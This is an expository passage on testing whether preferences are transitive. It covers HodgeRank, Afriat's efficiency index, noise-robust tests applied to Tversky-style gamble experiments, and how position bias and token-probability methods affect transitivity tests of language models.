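Each item's margins in the cyclic part sum to zero. For example, A gains 0.4 against B and 0.1 against D, and loses 0.5 against C. The squares of the agent's margins add up to 1.60, of which the ranking part accounts for 1.04 and the cyclic part for 0.56. About 35% of the variation in the margins is therefore cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The smaller it is, the more we can trust the scores. We can find the scores by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier than finding the fewest reversals.

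A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that the choices become intransitive when the cyclic part dominates the ranking part. For A and C, the ranking part favours A by 0.3, but the cyclic part favours C by 0.5, so C wins. For C and D, the ranking part favours C by 0.4 and the cyclic part favours D by only 0.2, so C still wins.

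HodgeRank is stricter than transitivity because it requires the margin of A over C to equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, for every triad. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to amounts of money, so the errors are in dollars. Someone who would pay $10 to move from A to B, $10 to move from B to C and $50 to move from A to C has a transitive ranking, but no set of dollar values for A, B and C fits all three amounts.

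When margins are calculated from choice probabilities, whether they add up depends on the scale. An agent that follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly might pick A over B and B over C with probability 0.9 each, and A over C with probability 0.988. If the margin is the probability of picking the first option minus the probability of picking the second, the margins are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.976. The first two sum to much more than the third, so HodgeRank finds a cyclic part even though the agent has a single fixed ranking. If the margin is the logarithm of the odds, the margins add up exactly and the cyclic part disappears. Jiang and colleagues allow either choice. A large cyclic part on one scale may only mean that the scale fits poorly.

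HodgeRank is also useful when some comparisons are missing. Suppose an agent compares six items arranged in a ring, each only with its two neighbours, and always prefers the next item clockwise. These preferences form a cycle, but no triad has all three of its comparisons, so the count of cyclic triads is zero. HodgeRank separates this kind of inconsistency from inconsistency within triads. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if nearly all of the inconsistency is within triads, the ranking may still be reliable for items that are far apart in it. In their example, gourmets might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

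### Choices from a budget

Economists often have data on what people bought at various prices rather than on their choices between pairs of options. We can restate an example from Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) using a shopper who spends $100 a week on cheese and wine.

| | Price of cheese | Price of wine | Basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
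| Week 1 | $5 | $10 | 4 cheeses, 8 bottles | $50 |
| Week 2 | $10 | $5 | 10 cheeses | $80 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket for half the money, so choosing the first reveals a preference for it. In week 2 the shopper could have bought the first basket and had $20 left over, so choosing the second reveals the opposite preference.

The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which covers chains of any length. If the shopper reveals a preference for X over Y and for Y over Z, we infer a preference for X over Z. Under GARP, the shopper must then never choose Z when X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

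Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, the most widely used measure of how far purchases depart from GARP. We count a basket as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e that leaves no violation. When e is below 0.8, the first basket no longer counts as affordable in week 2, so the contradiction disappears. The shopper's index is therefore 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

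Echenique argues that it is a mistake to say this shopper wastes 20% of their income, as many studies would, because no utility function fits the purchases and so it is unclear what the shopper could have achieved for less. If waste means paying more than necessary for the same baskets, the figure is 35%, since buying each basket in the other week would have cost $130 instead of $200. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a more careful interpretation. An index of 0.8 means that some utility function fits the purchases approximately, in the sense that the shopper could never have done as well as they did for less than 80% of what they spent. Echenique accepts this wording but notes that it is a much weaker claim than saying the shopper wastes a fifth of their income.

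The 35% is the shopper's money pump index. In principle, a trader could buy the second basket for $50 in week 1 and the first for $80 in week 2, and sell each to the shopper for $100 in the other week, making $70 on sales of $200. Andrews (2026), who also uses guaranteed betting losses to measure incoherent credences, compares the weaknesses of the two indices in *Revealed Rationality*. Suppose the first basket would have cost exactly $100 in week 2. The purchases still violate GARP, but Afriat's index is 1 because any e below 1 removes the contradiction. The money pump index does detect the violation, at 25%. But if the first basket had cost a cent more, the shopper could not have afforded it in week 2, and the money pump index would drop to zero. Andrews proves that Afriat's index almost never misses a violation in this way if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range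 and the shopper spends the whole budget.

Afriat's index also doesn't measure how often a person is inconsistent. Echenique describes Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of preferences and make ten purchases. Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates between them. Both have an index of 0.8. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) explains that this is because the index depends on the worst period, whereas an additive measure would compare total inefficiency with total spending. The Houtman-Maks index instead depends on how many purchases we must discard before the rest are consistent, which is one for Alice and five for Bob.

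In another of Echenique's examples, people whose two sets of preferences are further apart can get a higher score on Afriat's index. The same objection applies to the money pump index, so neither index reliably ranks people by how stable their preferences are.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply Afriat's index to a language model, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans, some of whom saw the altered versions described below.

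| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the original tasks, the model's average index was higher than people's in all four areas. The test could detect inconsistency, since 99.9% of simulated agents choosing at random violated GARP. But the model's index fell sharply when the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", or offered 11 options on the budget line instead of letting it choose any amount. People's index also fell, but by a smaller amount. The model's high index therefore depended on how the researchers presented the choice, even though the budgets were the same.

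A high index doesn't require much thought either. An agent that always spends half its points on each good, whatever the prices, would score exactly 1, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. With only two goods, purchases can't contain a longer cycle of revealed preferences unless two of them contradict each other. The study therefore tested whether pairs of GPT-3.5's choices contradicted each other, and transitivity added no further requirement. Testing for longer cycles without such contradictions would require at least three goods. Andrews suggests using richer tests of this kind on language models, since researchers can collect far more choices from them than from people.

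## Telling noise from real intransitivity in people

A person whose preferences are transitive can still answer in a cycle by making a mistake. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e, independently of the other answers. If only the comparison of A and C goes wrong, they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. The probability of this is e(1 − e)². If that comparison is the only one they get right, they produce the opposite cycle, with probability e²(1 − e). The chance of a cycle in one pass over the three pairs is therefore

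e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triads, and an error rate of 20% produces them in 16%. The students who compared their reasons for studying had cycles in about 5% of triads, which an error rate of just over 5% could explain.

Mistakes also produce one cycle more often than the other. At an error rate of 10%, the first cycle has a probability of 8.1% and the opposite one 0.9%. Errors alone can therefore easily cause an excess of cycles in one direction, as Birnbaum (2021) points out in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, although some researchers have treated such an excess as evidence of real intransitivity.

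Asking each question many times helps researchers tell random mistakes from real intransitivity. If a person has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time, their majority answers will eventually match that ranking. But people also change their minds, and someone who moves between transitive rankings can give majority answers that form a cycle. Researchers therefore have to distinguish real intransitivity from both mistakes and changes of mind.

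### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed the best-known experiment on this question. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he set out to show that people can be intransitive in a consistent and predictable way. His first experiment used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
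| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between A and E is harder to ignore. Under a rule Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder, a person chooses the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise chooses the larger prize. With a threshold of 2/24, this person chooses A over B and B over D for the larger prize, but D over A for the better chance. Unlike the coffee drinker, who is indifferent below the threshold, this person still prefers the larger prize there, so strict preferences can form a cycle.

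Eighteen students took a pretest. Eight of them tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between A and E, and only these eight continued. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair, with other choices mixed in, and played one chosen gamble for real money at the end of each session. The first participant picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but picked A over E only 15% of the time. This participant's majority choices therefore formed a cycle through all five gambles.

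Tversky reported that five of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST). In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in his statistical test and, after correcting it, found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of the original paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues applied a more accurate test and found three significant violations.

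### Testing a mixture of rankings

The count changed because WST consists of inequalities, which ordinary significance tests don't handle correctly. Suppose we test whether a coin lands heads at least half the time. If the coin is fair, about half of all samples will contain at least as many heads as tails. Those samples fit the hypothesis perfectly, so the test statistic, which measures misfit, is zero. Standard tables don't account for these zeros, so they give the wrong p-value. With several inequalities, the correct p-value depends on the shape of the permitted region near the data. Methods that take this into account are called order-constrained inference.

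Regenwetter and colleagues applied such a method to the triangle inequality instead of WST, because with five gambles that inequality is a complete test of whether a mixture of rankings fits. Six of the eight original participants had choice proportions that violated it, but only the third participant's violation was significant (p = 0.01). The sixth participant's was borderline (p = 0.05).

The fifth participant's data are like the coin example, with one violated inequality and a test statistic of 0.71. A standard table gives a p-value of 0.40, but the correct value is half that, 0.20. The first participant violated six of the 20 inequalities but had a p-value of 0.34. The largest violation exceeded the limit by 0.15, and changing three of 60 answers would have removed it.

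The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated the prizes for inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal average payoffs and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. Four students' proportions violated the triangle inequality in the set modelled on the 1969 gambles, and eight students' did in the set with equal average payoffs, but only one student's violation was significant in each set. There were no significant violations in the third set. The researchers concluded that violations were no more common than chance would produce, since 54 tests at the 5% level should give two or three false alarms. But both significant violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, which is harder to attribute to chance.

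Counting cycles would have given a different answer. One student's 20 passes through the first set contained 42 cyclic triads out of 200, yet their choice proportions fit a mixture perfectly. The student who failed the test had only 29. The first student's rate of 21% is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, and someone who tosses a coin for every pair satisfies the triangle inequality.

The researchers simulated 1,000 agents whose choice probabilities no mixture could produce, and the test correctly rejected the mixture for 76.6% of them. But the researchers drew these probabilities uniformly from everything outside the permitted region, so the figure does not measure how often the test would detect a person who follows Tversky's rule only some of the time.

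### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum objects that the triangle inequality can fail even for someone with a single transitive ranking. The adviser whose choices fit no mixture of rankings, for example, might always rank A above B above C but make mistakes on 10% of trials with A and B, 10% with B and C, and 30% with A and C. The mixture model attributes all variation in choices to changes of mind and none to mistakes.

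His other objection is that the order-constrained test treats a person's 20 answers about a pair as independent draws from the same distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues separated repeated questions with other choices to make this plausible. But if people change their minds gradually, answers given close together will agree more often than independent draws would. Birnbaum had reported signs of this in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. Other researchers disputed his analysis in 2013, and he defended it.

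His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. The researcher asks each question twice per session. Let p be the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers A to B, and e the probability of a mistake. Then

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
P(B both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

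The last probability does not depend on p, so the researcher can estimate the error rate from how often the two answers disagree. If they disagree 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%. The other two probabilities then give p.

Three pairs have eight possible patterns of true preference, two of them cyclic. The full model estimates how often the person has each pattern and a separate error rate for each pair. A test then checks whether the cyclic patterns could have a frequency of zero. Presenting each pair twice in a session makes this test sensitive. With a 10% error rate, someone with transitive preferences produces a cycle in 9% of passes through the pairs, but the same cycle in both passes only about 0.7% of the time.

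Birnbaum used the model in an online experiment with 24 students in April 2020. He took four sets of three gambles from an earlier study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna. One set is shown below. The prize depended on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn that held equal numbers of each colour.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

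X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Someone who always chooses the gamble that will probably pay more therefore has cyclic preferences, much as each of the three dice will probably beat the next. Each student faced every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. He excluded two students who answered more or less at random.

For 20 of the other 22, the most common pattern was transitive. Usually they preferred the safe gamble Y to X, and X to Z. But seven showed significant evidence of sometimes having cyclic preferences in at least one of the sets. One student was estimated to have the cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X about 95% of the time, and another to have the opposite cycle only 8% of the time. Across all the students, about 14% of true patterns were cyclic.

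One of the seven began with mostly transitive answers and later switched to intransitive ones. In each of the last eight sessions, this student gave the same cycle both times for all four sets of gambles. Yet over the whole experiment, the three choice probabilities in each set added up to between 1.52 and 1.78, well within the triangle inequality's limits of 1 and 2, because the totals also included the earlier transitive answers.

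The results also support his objection about independence. Students reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session and 18.1% between sessions, and independence failed for 18 of the 22 students. The other four each seemed to have kept a single preference pattern throughout.

The true-and-error model counts an answer as an error only if it fails to repeat, so if the layout of a question leads someone to misread it the same way twice, the model treats the mistake as a preference. Birnbaum reduced this risk by swapping the positions of the two gambles. The model also fit significantly badly for three of the 22 students, including the one who switched, although that student's raw answers clearly show the repeated cycles.

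### Using response times

Response times, like choices and their repetitions, provide evidence about noise. People answer easy questions faster and more consistently than hard ones, so mistakes tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use this pattern to find out which option a person prefers without assuming any particular distribution of errors.

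In their model, the person feels some pull towards A or B on each trial. The pull is a fixed strength of preference, v(A,B), plus noise that averages zero. The person picks A if the pull is positive and B if it is negative, and answers faster the stronger it is. Now suppose that, whatever deadline we set, the answers given before it include at least as many choices of A as of B. Since the answers before a deadline are those with a pull above some strength s, pulls stronger than s must favour A at least as often as B, for every s. The average pull is

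v(A,B) = ∫₀^∞ [P(pull > s) − P(pull < −s)] ds

and it cannot be negative if the term in brackets never is. The person therefore prefers A, or is at least indifferent. If the answers before some deadline favour A strictly, the preference is strict.

The example of the adviser with three teaching days shows how this can expose a false cycle. Suppose the places are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her, in order of distance. She picks A over B by a margin of 1 on two days, and B over A by a margin of 2 on the third. Larger margins produce faster answers, so her fastest answers are for B, although she picks A more often. The condition fails, so a researcher using this method would not infer that she prefers A to B, and would find no cycle.

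Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles much like Tversky's. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. In the scanner study, Participant 26's majority choices formed a cycle (55%, 80% and 60%), but response times did not confirm the last preference, so the cycle might be noise. Participant 27's majority choices also formed a cycle (65%, 90% and 60%), and response times confirmed all three preferences, which makes the cycle revealed rather than just apparent.

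The researchers calculated the rate of intransitivity using closed loops of options, such as A to B to C and back to A, whether or not the person's preferences ran in a cycle. They kept only the loops in which response times revealed every preference, about 21% of loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average, 19% of a person's loops in this group were truly intransitive in the first experiment and 14% in the second, close to the 21% and 15% of all loops that violated WST.

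Apart from exact ties, every cycle the method reveals is also a violation of WST, but the method confirmed only 19% of the WST violations in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be noise or real intransitivity.

The theorem holds for any distribution of noise, but it applies to the true distributions of choices and times, which the researchers had to estimate. The scanner study had 20 trials per pair, so a 60% majority is 12 choices out of 20. Someone with no preference would pick a given option at least that often about a quarter of the time. Even a result that rules out every model of noise could therefore come from an unlucky sample.

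### Weighing prizes against chances

Another way to tell whether cycles are real is to test whether a specific intransitive rule predicts them better than transitive models do. Ranyard and colleagues compared two such rules on the 1969 data and four replications. One is a threshold model based on the lexicographic semiorder. The other is an additive difference model, in which the person weighs the advantage in prize against the disadvantage in probability. The preference can reverse as the gambles get further apart, if differences in probability come to count for more relative to differences in prize.

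In the additive difference model, the strength of preference for the larger prize is a + bd, where d is the number of steps between the gambles, and a logistic curve turns this into a choice probability. The threshold model has one probability below the threshold and another above it. For Tversky's first participant, the best-fitting versions give these probabilities of choosing the larger prize:

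| Steps apart | Observed average | Additive difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The observed probability falls gradually instead of dropping at one point, so the additive difference model fits better. This participant seems to have weighed prizes against chances throughout, even when the chances differed only slightly.

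The researchers compared the models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over the parameter values that the model allows. A model that could fit almost any data assigns a low probability to each particular result, so fitting the data counts less in its favor. The researchers counted a factor above 3 as strong evidence.

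For six of the eight original participants, the best-supported model violated WST, and for three of those six it also violated the triangle inequality. Across all five studies, the data strongly supported a model that violated WST for 41 of the 90 people with usable data. Excluding the 13 people whom a pretest had selected as likely to be intransitive, the count is 31 of 77, or about 40%. The additive difference model did better than the threshold model for most of the 41.

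The first participant's data show how a Bayes factor can disagree with a significance test. The order-constrained test had given a p-value of 0.34, so a mixture of rankings could plausibly have produced the data. But the Bayes factor favoured the additive difference model over the mixture model by about 14,000 to 1. The results differ because the significance test checks whether the data are too surprising for *any* mixture, while the Bayes factor compares how well each model predicted the data on average. The mixture model's average is low because it allows a huge range of choice probabilities, most of which are far from this participant's. Some particular mixture might still predict the data nearly as well as the additive difference model, but nobody had specified it in advance.

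One set of choices predicts another, which is better evidence that these patterns are not accidents. In four of the studies, the researchers could use a pretest or a separate set of choices to predict who would violate WST. A model with such violations had strong support in 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate WST, compared with 5 of the 31 they did not expect to. Random mistakes would not produce such a difference, but a stable mixture of transitive rankings could, because it would violate WST in the same way each time.

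Evidence also suggests that neither rule describes people's choices in general. Both rules compare gambles one feature at a time, so a feature that is the same in both gambles cannot affect the choice. Suppose a person must choose between a gamble that pays $95 or $5 and one that pays $55 or $20, with a 95% chance of the larger prize in each. Under either rule, lowering both chances to 10% should not change the choice. According to Birnbaum, two large studies found that it often does, even among the few people who were systematically intransitive. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. The additive difference model may therefore summarise choices among Tversky's five gambles well without describing how people make them.

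### Where the methods agree and disagree

Cycles are not the norm under any of the methods, even with gambles that researchers designed to provoke them. The methods also give the same result for some of the clearest individual cases. Tversky's third and sixth participants fail the tests of both WST and the triangle inequality, though the sixth only just fails the triangle inequality, and Bayes factors favour an intransitive model for both. Birnbaum reports a similar match in an experiment by Johannes Müller-Trede and colleagues that used unfamiliar or missing information to induce cycles. Five of 22 people violated the triangle inequality, and the true-and-error model identified the same five.

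Three imaginary people show where the methods give different results. The first is the adviser, whose ranking is always transitive but changes from day to day. The second always has the same ranking but makes mistakes on 10%, 10% and 30% of trials. The third has cyclic preferences in every session, but the cycle runs in one direction in half the sessions and in the opposite direction in the rest.

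| Person | WST | Triangle inequality | True-and-error model | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes transitive rankings | Fails | Passes | No cycle | No cycle |
| One ranking, with mistakes | Passes | Fails | No cycle | No cycle |
| Alternates between opposite cycles | Passes | Passes | Cycle | No cycle |

The true-and-error model gets all three right, but only if preferences stay fixed within a session. Suppose the adviser picked a new ranking at random before every question. She would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, with every answer independent of the others. A person who always had the cyclic preferences and made mistakes a third of the time would produce the same data, so the model would wrongly classify the adviser as intransitive. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the test of transitivity still worked when preferences changed within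 a session, but no analysis of the choices alone could distinguish these two people. The model's accuracy for real people therefore depends on how quickly they change their minds. Birnbaum found that reversals are rarer within sessions than between them, which is evidence against a new ranking for every question but does not show that preferences never change within a session.

The response-time method depends instead on people answering faster when their preference is stronger. It found no real cycle in the adviser's answers because she answered faster when one place was much closer than the other. If she took equally long whatever the distances, two-thirds of her answers before any deadline would favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. The method would then report a real cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day. It misses the third person's cycles because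 opposite preferences cancel out, so the average strength of preference is zero for every pair.

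## How answers are drawn from a language model

With some language models, researchers can read choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated trials. But these probabilities depend on the question's layout, and whether the model passes a test of transitivity can depend on how researchers combine the probabilities from different layouts.

### From a question to a choice probability

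Suppose we want to know how often a model picks A over B. We list A as option 1 and B as option 2, and tell the model to reply with only the number. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Since "1" and "2" are each one token, the first token of the reply is the model's choice.

The model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score u(i), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

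P(i) = e^(u(i)/τ) / Σ e^(u(j)/τ)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature setting. Some of the probability goes to tokens other than the two labels, so we divide each label's probability by the total for both. We then ask again with B as option 1. The figures below are invented.

| | P("1") | P("2") | Other tokens | p(A,B) after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
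| B listed first | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Repeating this for every pair gives a full table of choice probabilities. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, or 2,450 questions if we present each pair in both orders.

Wasson and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 would square the odds between the two labels. Squaring the odds never changes which label is more probable, so it can't affect weak stochastic transitivity (WST), but it can affect the triangle inequality. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.6 each, the sum is 1.8, which is below the maximum of 2 for a mixture of orders. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability rises to 0.69 and the sum exceeds that maximum at 2.08.

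The formula is equivalent to a random utility model in which the logits are the scores. This equivalence doesn't guarantee transitivity. Buchanan and Foster point out that the options within one question always have an order, but that the model can score the same option differently when we pair it with a different option.

Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, which is why Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude. Researchers can instead sample many replies and count them. Buchanan and Foster asked Claude and GPT models each question in their transitivity test 25 times. Sampling adds error, which can create a false cycle or hide a real one. If a model picks A over B 55% of the time, the majority of 25 replies will still favour B about 31% of the time.

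### What the answers leave out

Reading the first-token probabilities avoids sampling error, but the first token may not reflect what the model would go on to write. A refusal might begin with "I", for example, and normalising over the answer options would discard it. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written replies of models trained to follow instructions. The probabilities matched the replies very poorly, especially on sensitive topics where refusals were likely. They were also more sensitive to the format of the question than the replies were.

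One precaution is to check how much probability the two labels receive before normalising. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the labels received at least 98% on average for every model, but in Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. When the labels receive too little, token probabilities and sampled replies can give noticeably different results. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared the two methods in an experiment on whether models believe that certain entities are real, and found sharper differences in belief with sampled replies.

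First-token probabilities also miss any reasoning the model would do before answering. If we let it reason first, as one of the prompts in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does, the probability of its final answer would depend on the reasoning it had just written, which might differ in another run. To estimate how often the model picks A overall, we would have to sample many complete replies.

Neither method shows whether a model would decline to choose if given the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends", which they did between 48% and 100% of the time. But *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias and found that this rarely changed the models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

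These results are compatible. Suppose a model declines to choose 90% of the time and picks A in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. If forced to choose, it might pick A 90% of the time, just as a model that never declines might. We would correctly learn which option it favors, but not that it usually has no preference. A cycle of forced choices could therefore consist of three pairs that the model would have called equal.

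### Position bias

In the invented example, the model prefers whichever option comes first. Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. The odds of picking A are 4 to 1 when A comes first and 2 to 3 when it comes second. If coming first multiplies an option's odds by a fixed factor, that factor is about 2.4. Without it, the odds of A would be about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 0.62. Buchanan and Foster make this correction by averaging the log odds from the two orders. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.60. If the factor is the same in both orders, the two methods always identify the same preferred option, but their estimates of how strongly the model prefers it can differ considerably.

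Presenting each pair of options in only one order can be misleading. A model that always picks the first option appears to have the ranking ABC if we ask about A and B, then B and C, then A and C. If we list C first in the last question, it appears to have a cycle. When we average over both orders, every probability is 1/2, which satisfies WST, strong stochastic transitivity (SST) and the triangle inequality, even though the model's choices don't depend on what the options are.

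Buchanan and Foster measured position bias by offering twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. An unbiased model would give each label a 50% probability, but nine of the twelve gave one label more than 95% on average. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, however, eleven models passed between 95.7% and 100% of the triads scored for transitivity, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, passed 85.7%.

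The researchers measured position bias in seven of the models by counting how often position determined the choice, meaning that the model picked the same position again after the two options were swapped. A model can have a strong position bias and still have nearly transitive preferences, because position matters most when the model prefers the options about equally.

| Type of choice | Decided by position |
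|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The model's estimated utilities are equal | 42% |

The triads contained equal numbers of these three types, so a third of the comparisons had an obvious answer, which makes a high transitivity score easier to achieve. The scores also depended on wording. When the researchers presented the portfolios in a compact table, Ministral 3 8B treated identical portfolios much more evenly, but its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.893.

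*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets position bias as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split. Utility models fitted to these averages predicted new choices better than utility models fitted without averaging. The portfolio results partly support this interpretation, but position also decided 14% of choices that involved a real trade-off.

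Position bias can also vary between tasks and even between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined how models choose between model-written and human-written texts. In one set of runs, Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of choices about its own product descriptions by position. It favoured the model-written text in 83% of the remaining choices, but in only 63% of all choices. In two runs of the same task on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% and 49% of the time. Reasoning does not reliably remove the bias either. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias became stronger in three and reversed direction in the fourth.

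### Ten Llama models and Tversky's gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the kind of gambles that Tversky had used with students. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to converse and follow instructions.

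The researchers used five sets of five gambles, three of them based on Tversky's. They wrote each question in six formats, with chances as fractions or percentages and prizes as "5.00", "5.00 dollars" or "$5.00". They asked every question in both orders with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random draws, for a total of 60,000 choices. Some base models didn't give a usable answer. One wrote that it chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither, and then that it couldn't choose. The researchers therefore limited every reply to one token.

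For each language model, gamble set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, one for WST and one for the mixture of orders. Each factor compared a transitive model with an unconstrained one that allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a factor below 0.316 as a violation and one above 3.16 as substantial support for the transitive model.

Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, ten for the mixture and one for WST. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, though the wording didn't change the gambles. The researchers suggest that the additional training may have made the answers more variable, but did not test this.

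The low number of violations is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because Song and colleagues combined the two presentation orders before testing. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20, about the same as a model that chose at random. With five gambles, about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy WST and 5% fit a mixture. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor can't exceed about 8 for WST or 20 for the mixture. Always picking the first gamble would give a Bayes factor of about 1 for WST and close to 20 for the mixture. The mixture did best in most of the actual tests, and consistently for base models, so some of its support may have come from models that chose by position or at random.

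### Seven moral principles

In their main analysis, Wasson and colleagues read token probabilities instead of sampling answers, and tested the two orders separately instead of pooling them. They used five models with reasoning turned off: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

Each question described two acts and asked which was morally worse. Every act violated one of seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for others' physical well-being, or care for their emotional well-being. For example, a boy setting traps for stray cats violated physical care, and an American ambassador in Britain joking about how stupid Americans are violated loyalty. The researchers sorted the acts into six blocks by severity, each with one act per principle. The seven acts in a block make 21 pairs. Testing five models on six blocks in two orders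 gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

Each set was tested for weak stochastic transitivity (WST), for a stricter version in which the model follows one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair, and for consistency with a mixture of rankings. Satisfying the triangle inequalities does not guarantee that such a mixture exists for seven items, so a computer searched for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce all 21 probabilities.

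| | Sets | WST | 0.9 threshold | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 together | 36 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 sets that satisfied WST are far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking. But only GPT-5.2 often followed its ranking firmly. The mixture failed in 47 of 60 sets, compared with ten violations in Song and colleagues' 300 tests. The two studies used different models, questions and standards for a violation. Song and colleagues required substantial evidence of a violation from sampled answers, whereas with exact probabilities even a small departure counts. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each, and A over C with probability 0.90. These choices meet the 0.9 threshold but exceed the triangle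 inequality's limit by 0.08. The 47 failures could therefore range from slight to severe.

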